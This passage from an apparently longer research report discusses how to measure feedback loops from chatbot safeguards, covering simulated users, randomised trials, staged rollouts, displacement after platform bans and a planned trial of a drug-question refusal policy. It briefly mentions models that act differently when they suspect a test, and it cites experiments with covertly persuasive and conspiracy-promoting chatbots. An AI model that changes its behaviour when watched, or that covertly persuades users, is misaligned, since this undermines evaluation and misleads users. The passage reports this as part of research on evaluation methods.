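A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Neither Weilnhammer and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues saw a chatbot recognise that it was talking to a simulated user, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and both studies used models that are no longer the most capable. The hacking tests suggested that suspecting a test could also make a model behave worse than it would in real use.

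Developers can check for such problems by comparing simulated conversations with real ones. When the results differ, as they did in OpenAI's self-harm tests of GPT-5.6, neither result is enough to reassure users until the developer knows why.

### When a simulated user leaves

None of these conversation tests lets a user take a request to another chatbot. In CoMPASS, simulated users could end the chat after repeated refusals, and most of the attached users did so with Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest, and best, score of the eight models. A real person who left might call a friend or might open the older Grok model, which had the worst score, about seven times Haiku's according to the first judge, but Haiku's score would be the same either way.

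Adding a second chatbot would be simple, but the simulator would then have to predict when the user switches, and simulators are poor at imitating frustration. A better approach is to run each possibility separately. In one set of runs, the first chatbot answers the request. In another, it refuses and the user stops. In a third, it refuses and the user repeats the request to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

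Comparing the harm in these three sets gives an estimate of the break-even share described earlier, but measuring how many people switch requires following real users.

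## How can these loops be measured with real users?

Random assignment gives the strongest evidence that a chatbot's design or a safeguard changed what people did, because only chance decides who gets it. But most randomised trials test only one part of a loop, the system's effect on the user. To test the other parts, researchers have to let people choose how often they return to the chatbot, find out which other tools they use, and keep following them after they leave it.

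### Trials that last for weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers with 981 people, who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject the person liked.

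Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those with either voice ended the trial slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those using text. But the expressive voice led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If longer use makes people more dependent, comparing people with equal use leaves out part of the voice's effect. A study of a loop therefore needs to also report the total effect of the design, including any effect from extra use.

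Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This looks like a loop, but nobody randomly assigned the amount of use, and people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. Randomly giving some people a daily time limit would help separate the two explanations. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't tell whether the small average fall in loneliness came from ChatGPT or from something else, such as the season.

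In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a small influence repeated for weeks adds up to a large one. The study had 3,160 participants. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

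The subject may have come up too rarely for the covert arguments to matter, and the effect of the open conversation may have had less time to fade. The covert chatbot also argued against people's views, whereas a sycophantic one supports them, so the trial doesn't rule out a loop of growing agreement. But the result is a good reason not to estimate a long-term effect by multiplying a short-term one.

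Fading limits how far such effects can build up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If 40% of any effect survives each month, and a user has one equally persuasive conversation every month, the total shift would never exceed 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of the first conversation. Adding up eight conversations without accounting for fading would predict a shift eight times that of the first. If a trial found that people's views kept moving well past the 1.7 limit, that would be evidence that something was reinforcing the effect.

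Longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 439 (37%) completed a second survey about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots and were kept in the analysis. A company that looked only at its active accounts would have missed them. The researchers also used a statistical correction for drop-outs, but any such correction depends on assumptions about people who didn't reply.

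### Rolling out a safeguard in stages

A company that plans to give everyone a new safeguard can still run an experiment by randomly choosing who gets it first. It might start with a quarter of its users, add another quarter every four weeks, and hold back a small group for six months. After eight weeks, the first group will have had the safeguard for all eight, the second for four, and the fourth not at all. Comparing them on the same date removes the effect of news, holidays and other changes that reach everyone. If the difference between the first group and the held-back group keeps growing, the safeguard may have started a reinforcing loop.

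The held-back group matters because some side effects take months to appear, and the comparison ends once every user has the safeguard. The group can be a small share of users, but detecting a change in a rare harm takes many people. Suppose a harm affects 1 user in 10,000 over the study and a safeguard cuts it by 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 3.5 million people in each group. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so holding back 1% of them would have provided 5 million. For a harm that affects 1 user in 100, detecting the same relative change takes only about 35,000 people per group.

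Giving the safeguard to a random group of users can show how it changes their behaviour, but may miss the loop that runs through training. If the company trains one new model on everyone's ratings and gives it to both groups, the safeguard's effect on the ratings also reaches the group without the safeguard. To test this loop, the company would have to train a separate model on each group's data and compare the two over several rounds. Differences between training runs would add noise, so a single pair of models would be weak evidence. Companies could start with small models, which are cheap enough to train many times.

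### Why short tests can reward the harm

Companies already run many short A/B tests, but these often measure satisfaction or use, which harmful behaviour can increase. One such test misled OpenAI about GPT-4o. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The chatbot argued for the theory with some people and against it with others. When it promoted the theory, people came away trusting AI more and rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative, so a company using those ratings to choose between the two versions would have picked the one that misled people.

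Users can also report high satisfaction when some of their tasks fail. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) had 26 college students submit their ChatGPT conversations through a browser extension for two weeks and report what they had wanted to achieve and how it went. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, but 23.1% of the tasks failed. Conversations with several turns failed 2.5 times as often as single exchanges, so in this small pilot a longer conversation was often a sign of difficulty. A company that treated longer conversations as a sign of success might have favoured the less helpful product.

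People who leave can distort the results even when a company measures harm directly. In the invented example below, a company tests a stricter refusal policy on half of 20,000 users.

| | Old policy | Stricter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Users at the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Users who stayed | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Harmed among those who stayed | 200 (2.0%) | 90 (1.0%) |
| Harmed among those who left | 0 | 150 |
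| Total harmed | 200 (2.0%) | 240 (2.4%) |

In the company's own records, the stricter policy would appear to halve the rate of harm, even though total harm rose by a fifth. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing everyone they assigned to each treatment, including those who stopped taking it. A chatbot company can do the same only if it can find out what happened to people after they left.

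### What happened after age-check laws

When researchers can't randomise a change, they can compare people before and after it, ideally alongside others it didn't affect. The US age-check laws for pornography show how much the answer depends on what researchers can observe.

Lang and colleagues compared Google searches in each state that passed a law with those in a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of states without one where searches had followed similar trends beforehand. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied were 51% lower than expected. Searches for a large site that ignored the laws were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPN services were 23.6% higher. The researchers had published their plan in advance, and the results held up when they analyzed the data in many other reasonable ways.

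The two percentages are measured from different starting totals, so they don't show that nearly all the lost users moved to the second site. If 1,000 searches fell by 51% and 400 rose by 48.1%, the first site would lose 510 searches and the second would gain only about 192. VPNs can also distort the results, because a search made through one can appear to come from a different state. The person would then appear in Google's data to have stopped searching in their own state.

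Brown and colleagues compared how their panel's browsing changed in states where Pornhub shut down with how it changed in other states over the same weeks. Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, but total time on adult sites fell by only 8%. The first figure is roughly what a company would see if it studied only its own product. The researchers also looked for movement to more than 200,000 smaller adult sites and found no sizable shift, so displaced users don't always move to the most obscure alternatives.

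The panel covered only adults, and the indirect evidence about minors was contradictory. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, which suggests that teenagers might also get around the block. But the fall was larger on computers in homes with children than on those in homes without. An average for adults is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the group a safeguard targets.

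The same method could work for chatbots if states or countries adopt rules on different dates. Researchers would still need separate data on health or safety to find out whether the people who moved came to more harm.

### Communities that moved after a ban

Social media moderators have long worried that banning a harmful group will make it worse elsewhere. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two Reddit communities that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. One, r/The_Donald, supported Donald Trump, and the other, r/Incels, was for men who called themselves involuntarily celibate. In the 120 days after each move, the new site had fewer active users, fewer newcomers and less posting than the Reddit community had in the 120 days before.

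In the data on r/The_Donald, the average number of posts per user rose from about 37 on Reddit to 69 on the new site, but the people whom researchers could match across the two sites by username posted less after the move. The average rose because the most active members were the most likely to move. Without matching individuals, the researchers could easily have concluded that the ban had made people more engaged.

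Less activity didn't always mean less harm per post. Former members of r/The_Donald became more toxic and more hostile to their opponents, while most changes among the incels weren't statistically significant. The matching covered only about 20% of the new Trump site's users and 13% of the incel site's, and people who kept their old names may differ from those who didn't.

Closing a site can have a different result when its users have alternatives ready. Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, went offline in January 2021 after the attack on the US Capitol. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used browsing panels that covered 112,705 people across many sites. While Parler was offline, other fringe networks such as Gab and Rumble grew, and total activity on fringe social media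 increased. Part of that total may reflect the political turmoil of those weeks, so the researchers also needed to examine what Parler's own users did.

People who move can also harm those who were already at the destination. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) studied Voat, a site that took in users after four waves of Reddit bans. Toxicity in its general-interest communities doubled, although fewer than 5% of newcomers reached central positions in most months. The break-even formula would leave out this harm if *k* included only what happened to the people who moved. A chatbot could have a similar problem if it were trained on ratings from newcomers who wanted harmful answers.

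Some people respond to a restriction by seeking help. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) examined a Reddit group for people trying to leave misogynist movements. After Reddit banned one community from such a movement, activity in the support group stayed above its earlier level, and the researchers conclude that the bans prompted some people to seek help. A study of chatbot refusals should likewise count people who turn to a doctor or a friend, as well as those who turn to an uncensored model.

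Users' talk about leaving a platform is a poor measure of whether they leave. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), which also studied moves to Voat, reports that discussion of migration can differ from actual activity at the destination. The same caution applies to chatbot users' posts about switching to a competitor.

### How much of the harm moved?

Criminologists face this problem when police or new locks make one area safer and crime may move next door. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient to compare the change nearby with the change in the protected area. Let *R* be the number of incidents in the protected area, *D* the number in the area where they might move, and *C* the number in an unaffected control area. With b for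 before and a for after, the quotient is

WDQ = (*D*a/*C*a − *D*b/*C*b) / (*R*a/*C*a − *R*b/*C*b)

For AI, *R* could count incidents on a protected chatbot and *D* those on other tools. In an invented example, a new safeguard cuts incidents on the chatbot from 100 to 60, while incidents elsewhere rise from 50 to 70 and a control count stays at 1,000. The top of the fraction is 0.02 and the bottom is −0.04, so the quotient is −0.5, meaning that half of the reduction has moved elsewhere.

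A quotient between 0 and −1 means some harm moved, but less than the safeguard removed. Below −1, more harm moved than the safeguard removed. A positive quotient means incidents also fell in the neighbouring area, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. These readings apply only if incidents fell in the protected area, because otherwise the safeguard removed no harm that could have moved.

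The control count keeps general growth from being mistaken for displacement. If the control count in the example had risen from 1,000 to 1,250, much of the increase elsewhere would have happened anyway, and the quotient would be only about −0.12.

The COPS Office's *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a US Justice Department guide for police, advises measuring the severity of displaced crime as well as its volume. In the invented example, the safeguard removes 40 incidents and 20 appear elsewhere. If each of those 20 does three times as much harm as an incident on the chatbot, total harm rises by the equivalent of 20 chatbot incidents. With a quotient of −0.5, total harm rises whenever a displaced incident is more than twice as harmful as one on the chatbot.

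The guide also includes a real case from Lancashire, England, where police and other agencies worked to reduce crime in a deprived neighbourhood. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 there and from 178 to 157 nearby, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. These counts give a quotient of about +0.26, although the guide prints 0.411. The guide estimates that the project prevented about 131 crimes across both areas. According to the guide, diffusion is generally as likely as displacement.

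Small counts make the quotient unreliable. In the invented example, incidents across both places fell by 20, from 150 to 130. But if incidents occur independently, the 95% range for that change runs from a fall of about 53 to a rise of about 13, before including uncertainty in the control count. *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler, 2018) explains that the quotient has no usable confidence interval, and offers a statistic based on differences between counts that has one.

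Deciding where to look for displaced harm is also hard. The COPS Office recommends choosing an area that offenders could plausibly move to, that is about the same size as the protected one, and that has no other new measures. If researchers count incidents across every chatbot, they won't notice an extra 20. If they watch one uncensored model, they may miss people who went to another. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, a review of policing studies, notes that most tests looked only at crime "moving around the corner". AI tools have no physical neighbourhood, so researchers have to ask or observe users to learn which tools are close substitutes.

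### A plan for testing one refusal policy

Suppose a company's chatbot refuses all questions about doses and combinations of recreational drugs. The company is considering giving careful answers instead, which would explain the dangers and the signs of an overdose. It wants to know which policy leads to fewer injuries, wherever they happen.

Researchers first draw a diagram of the suspected loop, in which refused users go to a tool without safety advice, some are injured, and reports of AI-related injuries lead companies to refuse more questions. The diagram should also include effects in the other direction. A refusal may persuade someone not to take a drug, and a careful answer may make someone feel safe enough to take more of it. A trial of users can test every link except the last, from injury reports to more refusals. To test that link, researchers need the company's records of which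 incidents led it to change its policies.

Researchers then track each person rather than each account, including when participants turn to other chatbots, search engines, forums, friends and doctors. Adults who use drugs are enrolled before they ask the chatbot anything, because people who expect a refusal may never ask. The researchers randomly assign each participant to one policy for the whole study, and they assign people who live together to the same policy so that they don't share answers across groups.

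The main outcome is the share of people in each group who have a drug injury that needs medical care. Participants report injuries every two weeks, and the researchers check these reports against medical records if participants consent. The researchers also report satisfaction and continued use, but don't use them to judge which policy is better.

A 12-week study might be long enough, depending on the loop's gain. If people ask about drugs weekly and each week counts as one round of the loop, nearly all of the eventual change would appear within 12 weeks at a gain of 0.5, but only about 72% of it would at a gain of 0.9. If the difference between the groups is still growing in week 12, the study should continue.

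In the earlier example of drug questions, 2% of people were injured after careful answers, compared with 3.2% when the chatbot refused and 40% of users went elsewhere. A study would need about 2,750 people per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If only 37% completed it, as in the Character.AI survey, it would need to enrol about 7,400 per policy. Extra recruits wouldn't correct the bias if injured people were more likely to drop out, so researchers should spend part of their budget on finding those who stop replying.

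To estimate displacement, researchers record how many people in the refused and answered groups take a drug question to another tool. Suppose 45% of refused users do this within a week, as do 15% of users who got an answer, perhaps to check it. The refusal then raised the share by 30 percentage points, so reporting the full 45% would exaggerate its effect. Chat logs like those Kireyev used can't provide these figures.

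No single company can collect these data, because each sees only its own product. Participants could install tracking software like that used in the browsing panels, or donate conversations through an extension like the one Ojewale and colleagues built. An independent research body could match consenting users' records across several companies and publish only totals, so no company would see a competitor's logs. But people who agree to such tracking may be less likely than others to use illegal drugs or uncensored models, or may change their behaviour because someone is watching.

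Researchers have to rely on surveys to study the use of models that run on people's own computers. One way to get more honest answers is to have each person flip a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. If 60% say yes when asked whether they have used such a model, about 20% probably have. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" was true, but the coin flips add noise, so the survey needs many more people.

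Before the trial starts, an independent safety board sets a stopping rule. It might review the injuries after weeks 4 and 8 and stop the trial if one policy is clearly more dangerous. It would also hold an immediate review after a death or other severe event. Early reviews need a stricter standard of evidence than the final one, because each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the policies were equally safe, five reviews at the usual 5% significance level would still find a difference about 14% of the time. The board should not stop the trial just because users prefer one policy or injuries fall early on, since harm from people moving elsewhere may take longer to appear.

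Withholding a safeguard is hard to justify when there is good evidence that it works. This trial is easier to defend because nobody knows which policy is safer, but the researchers still need informed consent and an independent ethics review. The trial should exclude minors. Users in both groups should get emergency advice if they describe an overdose, and crisis support if they mention suicide. Randomly loosening refusals would be much harder to justify for requests that put other people at risk, such as help with making a weapon. For those requests, researchers would have to rely more on simulations and natural experiments.

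The company should publish the plan before enrolling anyone, including the main outcome, the groups it will examine separately and the result that would make it change its policy. It should keep the same model throughout, or at least record every update, because a new model could change the results. Afterwards it should publish the findings whatever they are, the number of people it lost track of, and the exact wording of both policies so that other companies can repeat the trial.
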